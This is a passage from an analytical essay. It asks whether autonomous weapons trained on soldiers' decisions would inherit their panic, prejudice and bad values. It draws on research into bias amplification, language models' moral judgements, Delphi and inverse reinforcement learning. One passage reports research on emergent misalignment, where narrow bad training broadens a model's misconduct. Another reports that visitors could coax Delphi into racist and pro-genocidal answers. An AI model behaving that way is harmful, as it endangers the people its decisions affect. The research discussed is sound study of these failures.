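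The mathematics shows why. Researchers measure accuracy as a correlation between the ratings and what actually happened, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. Leaving out one term for the moment:

judge's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ

model's accuracy = G × Rₑ

Here *Rₑ* is how well the available facts can predict the outcome, *G* is how closely the judge's way of weighing those facts matches the best way, and *Rₛ* is how consistently the judge applies their own way. The model applies the judge's method with perfect consistency, so *Rₛ* drops out.

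Suppose that for a fair judge *G* is 0.9, *Rₑ* is 0.6 and *Rₛ* is 0.8 (these values are invented). The judge's accuracy is 0.43 and his model's is 0.54. Now suppose a prejudiced judge gives weight to the wrong facts, so that *G* is only 0.4. His accuracy is 0.19 and his model's is 0.24. The model is still more accurate than he is, but it reproduces his prejudice and is much less accurate than the model of the fair judge.

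The missing term represents information that the judge has but the equation leaves out. For example, a soldier who hears children laughing behind a wall may make a better decision than a model of his judgment that uses only the video.

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies of this kind, with 52 tasks and 1,110 models of individual judges. It reports that the models were more accurate than the judges in 42 tasks, although its list of results shows 35 clear wins for the models, 6 ties and 11 losses. The models' correlation was higher by 0.07 on average. The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, which is too small to rule out chance.

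In four of these tasks, the judges had to predict whether a prisoner or a psychiatric patient would become violent, which resembles judging a threat. The models' gains in those tasks were 0.06, 0.03, 0.00 and −0.01. These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to get a good judge of danger by modelling experienced people.

Gains can be larger when a program learns from many people at once. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied this in chess. The team took about a billion games from a public website and trained separate programs on the games of players rated no higher than 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The programs saw only lists of moves, without the rules, board positions or players' ratings, and were trained only to predict what came next.

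The team then varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a program plays the moves it rates most probable. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move with the probability it assigned to that move, and close to 0, it nearly always plays the most probable one. At the lowest temperature, the programs trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at a level of around 1,500, better than any player they had learned from.

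Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how weaker players lose. Such players may play sensibly for most of a game and then blunder at a critical moment, but they blunder in different ways. The good move is often the most common one, so a program that always plays the most common move avoids most of the blunders. They found that the low temperature improved play a lot in a few positions rather than a little in all of them.

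They also prove that a program cannot do better than its best teacher if it perfectly imitates the teachers' mixture of choices and samples from it. Suppose three players find the best move in 30, 40 and 50 per cent of positions. A program that samples from their choices finds it in 40 per cent, which is the average, and an average can't exceed the highest number in it.

The program trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. The team suspects that these players' moves were too similar, and found that in common positions their choices varied less than those of weaker players. If this is right, even in chess, learning from people stops helping once most of them make the same mistakes.

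The experiment shows that a program can outplay all the players it learned from, which counters the claim that decisions too bad to keep are also too bad to learn from. But Zhang and colleagues say the effect only removes errors and is not evidence that a program could find solutions beyond a human expert. By the same reasoning, a machine trained this way could show restraint more reliably than soldiers do, but only where restraint was already their most common choice.

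### A small bias that grew

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) found the opposite effect with pictures of faces. The researchers showed 50 people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were more sad, but people called 53 per cent of all the groups sad. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it called 65 per cent of 300 new groups sad.

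The network was nevertheless slightly more accurate than the people, at 66 per cent compared with 63 per cent. Together, these figures imply that people wrongly called about 40 per cent of the happy groups sad, while the network did so with about 49 per cent. The network was more accurate overall because it made far fewer errors on the sad groups. If "sad" meant "armed" and "happy" meant "unarmed", the network would be more accurate overall than the people it learned from, but it would shoot more unarmed people.

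Glickman and Sharot suspected that noise in the answers had made the bias grow. To test this, they trained the network on correct answers with a small bias added, so that 53 per cent were "sad". The network's bias stayed at 3 percentage points. When they used random answers with the same bias instead, the network called every group sad. Random answers are unrelated to the faces, so the network matches the most answers by always giving the slightly more common one.

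Panic at the checkpoint averaged out because holding fire was the right choice and clearly the most common one. But on a dark road where soldiers can barely see, their choices may be close to random, with slightly more than half of them firing. A machine trained on those choices might then fire every time. Learning from people is riskiest where they are guessing, which is also where an army would most like help.

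The bias also spread back to people. In a later stage, new participants judged groups of faces, saw the network's answer and could change their own. The share of groups they called sad before seeing the network's answer rose from about half at the start to 61 per cent by the last round. People who learned from other people's answers did not develop this bias. A soldier who supervises a biased machine may therefore come to share its bias and stop noticing it. If the army later trains a new machine on his decisions, the old machine will already have distorted them.

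### Moral choices by chatbots

Chess moves and sad faces involve no moral choice. The closest experiments on moral choices use language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to predict words from vast amounts of human writing. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared these models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models were GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, according to a preprint of the paper, and newer models have since replaced all three.

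In dilemmas between self-interest and the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. In moral dilemmas, they showed a stronger omission bias, which is a preference for doing nothing even when acting would have better results. In a second study with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found the omission bias again. They also found that the models, except for GPT-4o, tended to answer "no" whether that meant acting or doing nothing, a bias that people did not show. A model with this bias might say "no" both when asked whether to fire and when asked whether to hold fire.

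So a machine that learns from people can exaggerate their biases and also develop faults they never had. Omission bias might be welcome in a weapon, because it would make the weapon less likely to shoot. But only luck would ensure that all of a machine's faults made it safer, and a decision about someone's life should not depend on how the question is worded.

Single findings about chatbots may be unreliable. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change the models' answers. They conclude that earlier claims about the models' moral judgements do not hold up.

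Models also differ greatly. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, published in December 2025, put the trolley problem to two OpenAI models 1,000 times each. A runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it towards one. GPT-4o recommended pulling the lever in 41.5 per cent of its answers, and o1-mini in 99.2 per cent. When saving the group instead required pushing a man off a footbridge, GPT-4o never recommended it, but o1-mini did in 40 per cent of its answers. Evidently, not every model inherits a preference for inaction from human writing.

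Models also aren't always biased in the direction most people might expect. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials with nine models on dilemmas that mentioned characteristics such as those protected by discrimination law. All nine were biased, but the openly published models favoured marginalised groups more strongly. On the other hand, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) describes how language models generally tend to reproduce the most frequent patterns in their training data, which has an effect similar to taking the most common choice. Developers then train most chatbots further, often on comparisons between answers, so a finished chatbot's bias may come from either stage.

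A different worry is that bad training on one narrow task might worsen a model's conduct elsewhere. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and Betley and colleagues drew attention to it in 2025. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as broad but much stronger on some questions than others. They tried different training schedules but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. They also found that the narrow training changed the model's internal activity in similar ways on the training questions and on unrelated test questions, which may partly explain why the damage spreads.

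If a weapon used a general language model, a few thousand records from one brutal unit might do more harm than their small share of the training data suggests. Training the model to fire at farmers after curfew might also change how it treated prisoners. A small program that can only recognise objects at a bridge has much less other behaviour for bad training to affect. Because the effect on a general model's other behaviour is uneven, tests on a few kinds of situation could miss it.

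### Which failings would a machine inherit?

None of these experiments involved combat, so applying them to soldiers is an inference. But the difference between noise and shared bias doesn't depend on the subject, so whether a system learns a moral failing from soldiers should depend on whether the failing is common among them or varies from one soldier to another.

Momentary panic is the failing most likely to disappear, as it did in the checkpoint example when the machine took the soldiers' most common choice. Innocent mistakes of perception also disappear if they are scattered, such as when one soldier has the sun in his eyes, but they remain if most soldiers would make the same mistake in the same place.

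Anger is more difficult, because it has causes that the machine's data may include. Suppose soldiers wrongly fire at harmless cars in 10 per cent of cases on ordinary days, but in 60 per cent on days after they have lost a comrade, which are one day in ten. Over the whole record they fire in 15 per cent of cases:

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15%

A machine whose data cover only the car will always hold fire. If its data also include the unit's casualty reports, it will learn to hold fire on ordinary days and shoot after a death in the unit. It would behave like a grieving soldier without feeling grief. In the Iraq survey, troops who had lost a team member reported more violations, which suggests that such a pattern could well exist.

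A soldier's fear for his own life is even less like noise, because it makes almost every soldier at a checkpoint fire sooner than he would from safety. A machine that learned from these decisions would fire just as early, without the fear that can excuse a soldier for doing so. It would also lose one of the main advantages Arkin claims for machines, which is that they can wait longer before firing because they have no life to protect.

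A machine that learns from people will copy their prejudice if it is common. In Correll's experiments, participants typically needed less certainty to shoot a Black man than a white man. A machine trained on such choices would learn a separate threshold for each race, because two thresholds would predict the choices better than one. But prejudice held by a minority can be filtered out like random error. If 30 per cent of soldiers wrongly fire at members of some group and 70 per cent do not, a machine that takes the most common choice across the whole army will not fire. If the same machine were trained only on a platoon in which contempt for that group is normal, it would fire at them every time.

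The same is true of bad values. A majority would outvote the few troops in the Iraq survey who wanted to treat all noncombatants as insurgents. But fewer than half of the troops surveyed agreed that all noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, which suggests that following the majority wouldn't reliably protect civilians. Still, a questionnaire can't show what a machine would learn from the same troops' decisions to fire.

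With inverse reinforcement learning, a minority with bad values could influence the machine. Suppose 8 of 10 guards count one civilian life as two of their own, while the other 2 count it as nothing. If the engineers fit a single value to everyone's choices, the result will usually lie between 0 and 2, making the machine somewhat less careful than most of the guards. A machine that imitated the most common choice would not be affected by the two bad guards whenever the other eight agreed.

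Unfortunately, a method that removes rare vices also removes rare virtues. French tells the story of Michael Campbell, a US Marine colonel who commanded a tank unit in Somalia in the early 1990s. His orders were to destroy three enemy tanks at the edge of a poor settlement. As his unit approached, the tanks' turrets turned towards it, and his men shouted for permission to fire. Something made him hesitate, and he refused. Then the hatches opened and Somali children climbed out. The enemy had abandoned the tanks during the night, and the children had been playing in them.

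If nine in ten colonels would have fired, the most common choice would have been to kill the children. The nine wouldn't necessarily have been guilty of anything, since turrets turning towards you look like an attack. But a machine trained on all ten would treat Campbell's decision as a deviation from the pattern, just as it would treat a soldier's panic. The frequencies alone wouldn't show that the panic was a failing and Campbell's decision was good judgement. In the same way, a machine's behaviour might not reflect the mercy of the soldiers who spared the German at Anzio.

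### How bias would appear in targeting

The most detailed account of what these errors might look like in war is *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a 2025 report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). SIPRI based it on published research, five interviews and a workshop at which 15 experts discussed invented cases. The report shows how bias could cause harm, but can't show how often it does.

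SIPRI uses "bias" for an unintended tendency to treat some people worse than others in a way that is systematic and unfair. The definition covers a machine that has picked up soldiers' prejudice, but not a commander who deliberately enters a whole ethnic group as targets. Bias can come from the society that produced the data, from the engineers' choices, or from using the machine in a place or at a time that the data do not represent.

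A biased machine might mistake civilians for fighters. This is most likely where the enemy wears no uniform, because the machine then has to rely on indirect signs. If its training data associate groups of armed young men with the enemy, it may attack hunters or wedding guests firing into the air. Bruun and Bo, who summarise the report, say a system might also treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of an enemy, although many migrant workers use them.

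People made such assumptions before these machines existed. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, point to research on the assumption that men of a certain age in a certain place are lawful targets. If most of the analysts who labelled the data shared that bias, like the prejudice at the checkpoint, adding more analysts from the same army would not help, and the machine would apply it to every man of that age it detected.

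A biased system might also fail to detect some civilians. If it estimates how many people are in a building from phone activity, it will miss people without phones. Suppose 30 people are sheltering in a building but only 10 have phones switched on. A commander who relies on the system would weigh the military advantage against 10 lives instead of 30. Even if he weighed them fairly, he might order an attack he would have called excessive had he known the true number. SIPRI discusses this danger mainly for software that advises people, because experts widely agree that proportionality judgements cannot be left to an autonomous weapon.

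Surrender is difficult for a different reason. The workshop discussed an imaginary drone that would hold its attack if it recognised arms raised above the head. Several participants objected that people in different cultures surrender in different ways. Surrender is also rare compared with fighting, so the data contain few examples to learn from. A system trained on those data could therefore miss a surrender even if nobody was prejudiced and every soldier in the record accepted surrenders properly.

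The same is true of another of SIPRI's examples, a system that doesn't detect people in wheelchairs because its training pictures included none. Even a deeply prejudiced soldier can see the person in the chair. The machine has failed to learn something that nearly all people can do, rather than copied a human failing. Such failures arise easily. In an experiment French describes, researchers deliberately trained a program on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Given new pictures, the program called any animal a wolf if the background was snowy. The objection that machines copy human faults doesn't cover errors of this kind, so even training on a record of perfect decisions would not guarantee a good machine.

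The legal position depends largely on whether an army could have foreseen the bias. According to SIPRI, a commander who negligently fails to take feasible precautions can break the law even if he meant no harm, and those precautions arguably include care over the training data. It is less clear whether the ban on "adverse distinction", or discrimination on grounds such as race and religion, covers the choice of targets as well as the treatment of prisoners. But an army could hardly claim that deaths caused by the bias were unforeseeable if it knew its soldiers shared a prejudice, trained a weapon on their decisions and never checked the result.

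## Can the failings be filtered out?

An army that knows about its soldiers' failings can try to prevent the machine from learning them. It could train the machine on soldiers' calm judgements instead of their conduct, choose more carefully whom the machine learns from, infer the good values behind bad actions, or use records of what happened after people's decisions instead of the decisions themselves. Each remedy removes some failings but relies on something the army may not have.

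### Calm judgements

People often act worse than they know they should, so engineers could train a machine on soldiers' calm judgments of past shootings. This would work well for soldiers who fail to act on their values, but it would not correct bad values. A soldier who thinks that local people's lives count for little will probably still think so after a week's rest. Soldiers' opinions are also not always better than their conduct. In the Iraq survey, far more troops failed to agree that all noncombatants deserve respect than admitted to mistreating any, though some surely hid what they had done.

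A well-known attempt to train a machine on moral judgements is Delphi, which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. They took a language model that could already answer common-sense questions and trained it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. The judgements came from crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online), who were mostly educated, white Americans. Delphi learned to adjust its verdicts to the context. Although nobody had written a rule about bears and children, its verdict was "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and wrong again for killing one to please a child.

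Delphi's verdicts matched those of the crowdworkers 92.8 per cent of the time on situations it had not seen in training. GPT-3, a language model without this special training, matched them 60.2 per cent of the time, and the later GPT-4 did so 79.5 per cent of the time. Both GPT models are now several generations old, so the comparison is a poor guide to current models. The 92.8 per cent also measures agreement with the crowdworkers, so if they shared a prejudice, Delphi would score higher for repeating it. And some of the questions were hardly moral ones. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the first paper on Delphi, gives the example of drinking soy milk despite a soy allergy, which Delphi called "bad". That verdict is sound medical advice, but it isn't much evidence of moral sense.

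Jiang and her colleagues tested Delphi for prejudice by combining 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, which gave about 8,000 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers contradicted 1.3 per cent of them. The rate was 6.1 per cent for groups defined by wealth or class, and the answers were also more biased against people from regions in conflict, such as North Korea and the Middle East. This is worrying because autonomous weapons would mostly operate in such regions.

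Some of these errors may have accurately described an unjust world, since poor people often can't exercise the rights they have on paper. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", Delphi's answers contradicted only 0.2 per cent of the statements. They then trained a new version with extra judgements on questions from visitors to Delphi's public website, many of which concerned race, gender and other identities. The new version's error rate on the original wording was 0.7 per cent, half the earlier rate. So extra training data can reduce a bias, at least when the engineers know which groups to ask about.

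Other faults did not come from the crowdworkers, and calm teachers would not prevent errors that no teacher would make. Delphi called genocide "wrong", but called it "okay" when the phrase "if it creates jobs" was added. The team's earlier account, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), reports that Delphi approved of practising the drums at 12:15 but called it rude at 12:30, and that it called torturing a cat in secret "cruel" but found it "okay" if others don't see it. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors to the website found it fairly easy to get racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers.

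Delphi receives a sentence that already contains the relevant facts, such as that the bear was about to kill a child. With a weapon, someone first has to describe what happened, for example in a shooting at a checkpoint. Most reviewers may approve if they read that a soldier fired at a suspected bomber who ignored a signal to stop, but most will condemn him if they read that he fired at a commuter who braked late. Both sentences could describe the same event, and a prejudiced soldier will tend to write the first one. Reviewers should therefore see the recording rather than the soldier's report.

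They also need to judge the shooting itself, not just label what was in the scene. *Judging facts, judging norms* criticises a common assumption that a system that detects the relevant facts is therefore fit to help judge whether someone broke a rule.

### Better teachers

An army could instead train its machines only on the decisions of people whose judgement it respects. Unlike following the majority, this could preserve good judgement that is rare. A machine trained on the decisions of officers like Colonel Campbell might hold fire as he did in Somalia, provided the record included whatever made him hesitate.

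The US military's research agency, DARPA, is exploring a version of this idea in a programme called In the Moment, which tries to match software to trusted human decision-makers. It has mainly studied medical triage, the choice of whom to treat first when there are too many casualties to treat at once. Researchers in the programme have since tried the approach on civilian decisions, as in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025). Triage suits the idea because, as *ALIGN* (2025) points out, there is often no single correct answer. Two good medics may treat different patients first, and a third may be willing to leave the decision to software only if it decides roughly as she would.

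The software needs a description of how a particular medic decides. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) provides triage scenarios for this purpose, each with several possible answers that reflect different attributes of a decision-maker. These attributes include fairness, aversion to risk and "moral desert", or how far the medic favours more deserving patients. *DecisionFlow* (2025) uses six attributes, each of which can be high or low. In principle, a trusted medic could answer such questions, and engineers could then set the software to the same profile. *ALIGN* sets the profile by giving a language model written instructions that describe the attribute.

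In one of *ALIGN*'s examples, the casualties include a thief and a person who tried to stop him. When the researchers set the software to high moral desert, it chose to treat the second person first because he had more "moral merit". Many doctors would object that medical need should decide who is treated first. But the software succeeded at matching, because it did what a medic with that attribute would do.

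*DecisionFlow* includes "low fairness" among its targets, and *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* measures how well models match both the high and the low version of each attribute, so a model gets as much credit for imitating an unfair medic as a fair one. This is reasonable for testing whether software can follow a given profile, but it means that filtering out soldiers' failings depends on whose profile the army picks.

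Picking well is harder than it looks. Suppose 100 soldiers each decide what to do about 20 cars, and every one of them makes the wrong choice 10 per cent of the time. The chance that a soldier gets all 20 right is:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

About 12 soldiers will have a spotless record by luck. If the army chooses them as teachers, its teachers will be no better than the rest. Longer records would help, since hardly anyone with that error rate would judge 100 cars correctly, but few soldiers face so many serious decisions. The army would also have to know which decisions were wrong.

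Soldiers could be chosen as teachers by reputation instead of by counting their errors, but a unit may trust a sergeant because he fires early and brings everyone home. A small group of teachers also gives less protection against panic than a large one, because random errors cancel out better when more people contribute. If the chosen officers all went through the same academy, they may share its biases.

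When good medics disagree about triage, it makes sense to give each of them software that matches their own style. In combat, though, an army must not treat a soldier's contempt for civilians as a style to be respected. Matching software to its user is suitable for choices among acceptable options, but someone has to rule out the unacceptable ones first.

### The values behind the actions

Inverse reinforcement learning seems to offer a way to learn from flawed soldiers without copying their flaws. If a soldier cares about civilians but panics, the machine should learn his concern and not his panic. To do so, it would have to work out which of his actions came from his values and which from his flaws.

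Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed why this is impossible without further assumptions. They describe a person with three symbols:

- *R* is what the person values, expressed as a score for every action in every situation.
- *p* is the person's way of turning values into actions, including any panic, prejudice or muddle.
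- *π* is what the person actually does in every situation.

These are related by a simple equation:

π = p(R)

At best, a machine can observe *π*, and it has to work out *p* and *R* from it. This is like being told that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to say what they are. They could be 3 and 4, or 1 and 12, or −3 and −4.

Take a soldier who never shoots civilians on quiet days, but shoots one while his post is under attack. At least three explanations fit everything he does:

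| Explanation | What he values | How he acts on his values | What a machine with his values would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panic | Sparing civilians | Follows his values on quiet days, but shoots regardless when under attack | Spare civilians |
| Calm indifference | Sparing civilians only when he is safe | Always follows his values | Shoot civilians when under attack |
| Perversity | Killing civilians | Does the opposite of what he values on quiet days, and shoots regardless when under attack | Kill civilians whenever it can |

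The last explanation is absurd, but nothing in his behaviour rules it out. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any values can fit any behaviour. Their proof is that one can always add that the person ignores those values and acts as he does anyway.

More observation would not show which of the three explanations is right, although it can show whether guards hold fire only because an officer is watching. Even if the machine knew exactly what the soldier would do in every possible situation, all three explanations would still fit. If it then acted on the wrong one, its loss by the soldier's true standards could be at least half of the worst possible loss.

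Scientists who have several explanations for the same data usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. By this measure, one of the simplest explanations is that the soldier wants to do whatever he does and always does what he wants, because it requires little more than a description of his behaviour. Reversing both his values and his way of acting on them adds only two minus signs, so the perverse explanation is about as simple as the true one.

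The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify when the soldier panics, how badly and at what. Human biases have many such details. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true explanation is longer, but they present this as a conjecture. If they are right, a machine that looked for the simplest explanation would conclude that every shooting was what the soldier wanted.

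Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge one another's values and lapses, and they often agree. Since the mathematics applies to people too, they must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour alone. The researchers hope that a few modest assumptions of this kind would let a machine work out the rest from enough data.

The guards at the bridge show how this could work. In the formula for their choices, *w* was the number of guards' lives they treated as equal to one civilian life, and *k* was how consistently they acted on their values. Suppose that *w* is 2 and *k* is 7.3 for guards who have slept well. A man approaches, and firing would save an expected 0.3 guards and kill an expected 0.3 civilians. Firing has a value of 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.3, and the formula predicts that 10 per cent of guards will fire.

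After a night of shelling, 45 per cent of the same guards fire in the same situation. One explanation is that they now care less about civilians, with *w* down to about 1.1. Another is that *w* is still 2, but *k* has dropped to about 0.7, so they act on their values much less reliably. Both explanations fit the data perfectly. If the engineers assume that people's values don't change overnight, they can rule out the first explanation and keep the machine's *w* at 2, the same concern for civilians the guards had when rested.

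This assumption would be too weak if 80 per cent of the guards fired. The formula treats mistakes as random, so it never gives more than a 50 per cent chance to an action the guards think is worse. The engineers would also have to assume a particular flaw, such as fear pushing people towards firing. Each flaw they add makes the result depend more on their own view of human nature.

Evidence other than actions can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who stays in the game with a strong hand. She may have studied the cards and want to win money, or she may have studied her opponent's confident face, concluded that he will win, and want to please him by losing. Her reasoning would show which explanation is right. Similarly, a soldier's radio messages or later remorse may show whether he panicked, though treating remorse as a sign of good values is another assumption.

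The assumption that values are stable could also be false, because some guards may stop caring about civilians after a night of shelling. A court would need to know whether that had happened before it excused them, but an engineer may not need to, because wrongly assuming that the guards still cared would only give the machine better values than theirs. However, the same charitable assumption about the Russian drone crews in Kherson would imply that they valued civilians and kept attacking them by mistake. Engineers therefore need some idea of what good values are before they can decide whom to treat charitably.

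### Outcomes instead of decisions

All of these remedies rely on what people think or do. If most soldiers wrongly believe that men from one ethnic group are more dangerous, calm reflection may not change their minds, and the teachers may believe it too. Records of who was really armed could show that they are all wrong, so learning from outcomes can in principle remove even a prejudice that everyone shares.

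An influential study that used outcomes in this way looked at bail in the United States, where judges decide whether defendants wait for trial in jail or at home. The decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a program to predict what defendants would do, instead of what judges would decide. Their simulations suggested that such a program could reduce crime without jailing more people.

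The researchers knew what happened only to the defendants whom judges had released, and couldn't know what those in jail would have done if released. Differences between judges can partly solve this problem. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. A researcher can have the program choose 10 of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. The program and the strict judge have then each released 80 people, and the researcher knows what all of them went on to do. If the two judges see similar defendants, comparing the number of crimes committed by each group shows whether the program or the strict judge chose better.

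In war, the nearest thing to releasing a defendant is to hold fire. But a court knows the names of the people it releases and hears if the police arrest them again. When a guard lets a man cross a bridge, the man walks out of sight, and nobody learns whether he went home to his family or joined an ambush. Those whom the guard shoots will never show what they would have done. The records are therefore likely to look something like this:

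| Decision | Who the person was | Likely record |
|---|---|---|
| Fired | A fighter | A dead fighter |
| Fired | A civilian | Often a dead fighter too |
| Held fire | A fighter | An attack, if he makes one and someone links it to him |
| Held fire | A civilian | Nothing |

Wrongful shootings tend to disappear from such a record, while the worst consequences of restraint remain. Suppose an army shoots 100 people, of whom 60 are fighters and 40 are civilians. It records 30 of the civilians as fighters because it never finds out who they were. The record then lists 90 fighters and 10 civilians, so shooting appears to have been right in 90 per cent of cases instead of 60 per cent. A program trained on these outcomes would learn to shoot more people like the 30. If one of the men whom the guards let through comes back and kills a guard, everyone remembers it, but the record contains no outcome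 for the hundreds who went home.

Armies could sometimes collect better data. If soldiers search every car at a checkpoint, they learn which cars carried bombs without shooting anyone. Later investigations can also correct the record, but few armies would investigate every shooting as thoroughly as UN investigators did in Kherson.

Perfect records could show who was a fighter, which is most of what distinction requires, but they could not show whether an attack was proportionate. Suppose an attack on a bridge killed four civilians and delayed an enemy advance by a day. An investigator could establish both facts beyond doubt, but they would not show whether four deaths were excessive. Bail raises a milder form of the same problem, because judges may care about more than the one outcome that a program predicts. Choosing which outcomes count as good requires a moral judgement that can't be derived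 from the data.

### Why learn from decisions at all?

Each of these remedies needs a standard that does not come from the decisions. Reviewers have to recognize a bad shooting, and the army has to know which officers are fit to teach the machine. Engineers who infer values need an idea of which values are plausible, and those who learn from outcomes have to decide which outcomes are good. Critics can therefore call the plan circular, because the army cannot filter the decisions without an independent standard, and if it has one, it could program that standard into the machine instead of having the machine learn from the decisions.

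The argument leaves out the difference between recognising a good decision and stating the rule behind it, which was the reason for turning from written rules to examples. Jiang and colleagues defend Delphi in a similar way. When the truth would hurt a loved one, the rule against lying conflicts with the rule against hurting people one loves. Most people can judge a particular case of this kind without a third rule for which one takes priority.

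They trace the idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that one could discover people's moral principles by collecting their judgements on many cases and looking for patterns. Rawls later added that principles of justice must also be able to correct these judgements, since widely shared judgements can be unjust. On this view, a standard can be good enough to sort cases before anyone has stated it in full, and sorting the cases helps to improve it, so any circularity in the plan doesn't make it pointless.

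But this answer is a better defense of learning from examples than of learning from soldiers. Once reviewers have judged a recorded shooting, the machine learns from their verdict, and what the soldier did is only one of the options they considered. Combat records are still useful because they contain situations that nobody at a desk would invent, and occasionally a soldier does something wiser than any option the reviewers would have thought of. But since the reviewers now decide what the machine should learn, the most important question is whether they share the soldier's faults.

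Suppose a record contains 800 good decisions and 200 bad ones. Reviewers wrongly reject 5 per cent of the good decisions, which leaves 760. If the bad decisions came from panic, the reviewers might catch 90 per cent of them and let 20 through, so fewer than 3 per cent of the remaining decisions would be bad. If the bad decisions came from a prejudice that the reviewers share, they might catch only 20 per cent and let 160 through. More than 17 per cent of the remaining decisions would then be bad, only slightly below the original 20 per cent, and the army would believe that its data were clean. Reviewers from outside the army, including people from the communities where the machine will operate, would probably catch more, though armies are reluctant to show outsiders their footage.

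Reviewers can also recognise failings only in the cases they see. The machine has to extend their verdicts to new cases, and it can make serious errors even when the right verdict is obvious. Delphi, for example, approved of genocide that creates jobs, which any reviewer would reject without hesitation. To reduce such errors, Jiang and colleagues built a hybrid version that combines Delphi's verdicts with ten written principles, such as a rule against killing. It breaks a situation into parts, collects verdicts on them from Delphi and from the principles, and looks for the overall verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions. Given genocide in the name of the greater good, it discards the favourable verdict on "the greater good" and rejects the action as a whole.

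A weapon could use Arkin's ethical governor in a similar way, with a stricter division of labour. The learned program would propose attacks, and the governor would block any that broke a written rule, regardless of what the program had learned from its training data. An army can write a rule against attacking anyone identified as surrendering, so the program doesn't need to learn that rule from examples. It would only have to learn the judgements that people can make but can't put into words.

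Some judgements fall into neither group. When competent lawyers who know all the facts disagree about whether a strike was excessive, nobody can state the rule, or identify the right answer in a way that others accept. An army can still train a machine on such cases by following the majority or the lawyers it prefers, but this does not filter out the bad decisions, because there is no agreed way to tell which ones they are.

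## How could anyone test whether a machine does better?

Arkin's claim that a machine would do less wrong than soldiers is partly a claim about error rates. An army could test that part, however it built the machine, by putting soldiers and the machine through the same situations and counting how often each attacked someone they shouldn't have.

### What a fair comparison needs

Soldiers and machines have to be compared in the same situations, because some situations are much harder than others. Suppose soldiers in a crowded town make wrongful attacks in 5 per cent of encounters, while machines on an empty border do so in 2 per cent. The machines may still be worse, since soldiers posted to that border might have made wrongful attacks in only 1 per cent.

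The organisers also need to know the right answer to each test case. To test distinction, they can stage encounters and decide which actors play fighters and which play farmers. To test proportionality, they can use only clear cases, like the sniper on the apartment block, because the others have no agreed answer.

Testers have to count how many civilians the soldiers and the machine each attack, and how many fighters each of them misses. If they counted only attacks on civilians, a machine that never fires would get the best score, even though it would let every attacker through.

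Small tests can mislead. Suppose soldiers and a machine both have an error rate of 3.5 per cent, and each side faces 100 cases. In about one such test in six, the machine will make at least three fewer errors than the soldiers by luck alone. If the true rates were 5 per cent for soldiers and 2 per cent for the machine, the army would have to test each side on about 600 cases to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Tests for rare disasters have to be even larger. To be fairly sure that a machine makes some terrible mistake less than once in 1,000 encounters, the army would have to see about 3,000 encounters without one.

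Researchers have already run the human half of such a test. In the naval study that Heller cites, trained officers judged how threatening incoming aircraft were in six realistic 18-minute scenarios. They had radar signals, flight schedules, intercepted messages and the aircraft's changes in height and speed, all of which the researchers varied to expose particular biases. Heller reports no results for a machine in the same scenarios.

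A simulator test would probably make soldiers look better than they are in combat, because an officer in a simulator isn't afraid for his life or furious about a friend's death. In the Iraq survey, angrier troops reported more mistreatment. The test would also overrate the machine if its cameras were clean and nobody was trying to fool it.

The studies of military AI described below test machines without putting soldiers through the same situations, so none of them compares the two fairly. Battlefield reports can't replace a fair comparison. The drone that struck the gas station in Zaporizhzhia killed three civilians, but nobody can calculate an error rate from those deaths without knowing how many such drones flew and what the others hit.

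### Five per cent of what?

Even a published error rate may mean very little. According to Fakti.bg, the head of a company that trained a combat model on Ukraine's Avengers Labs archive claims that the rate of false signals during training was below 5 per cent. How much danger to civilians that implies depends on what the 5 per cent is a percentage of, and on how many of the people in view are fighters.

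Suppose a drone watches a town of 1,000 people, 20 of whom are fighters. Its software flags 95 per cent of fighters and 5 per cent of civilians:

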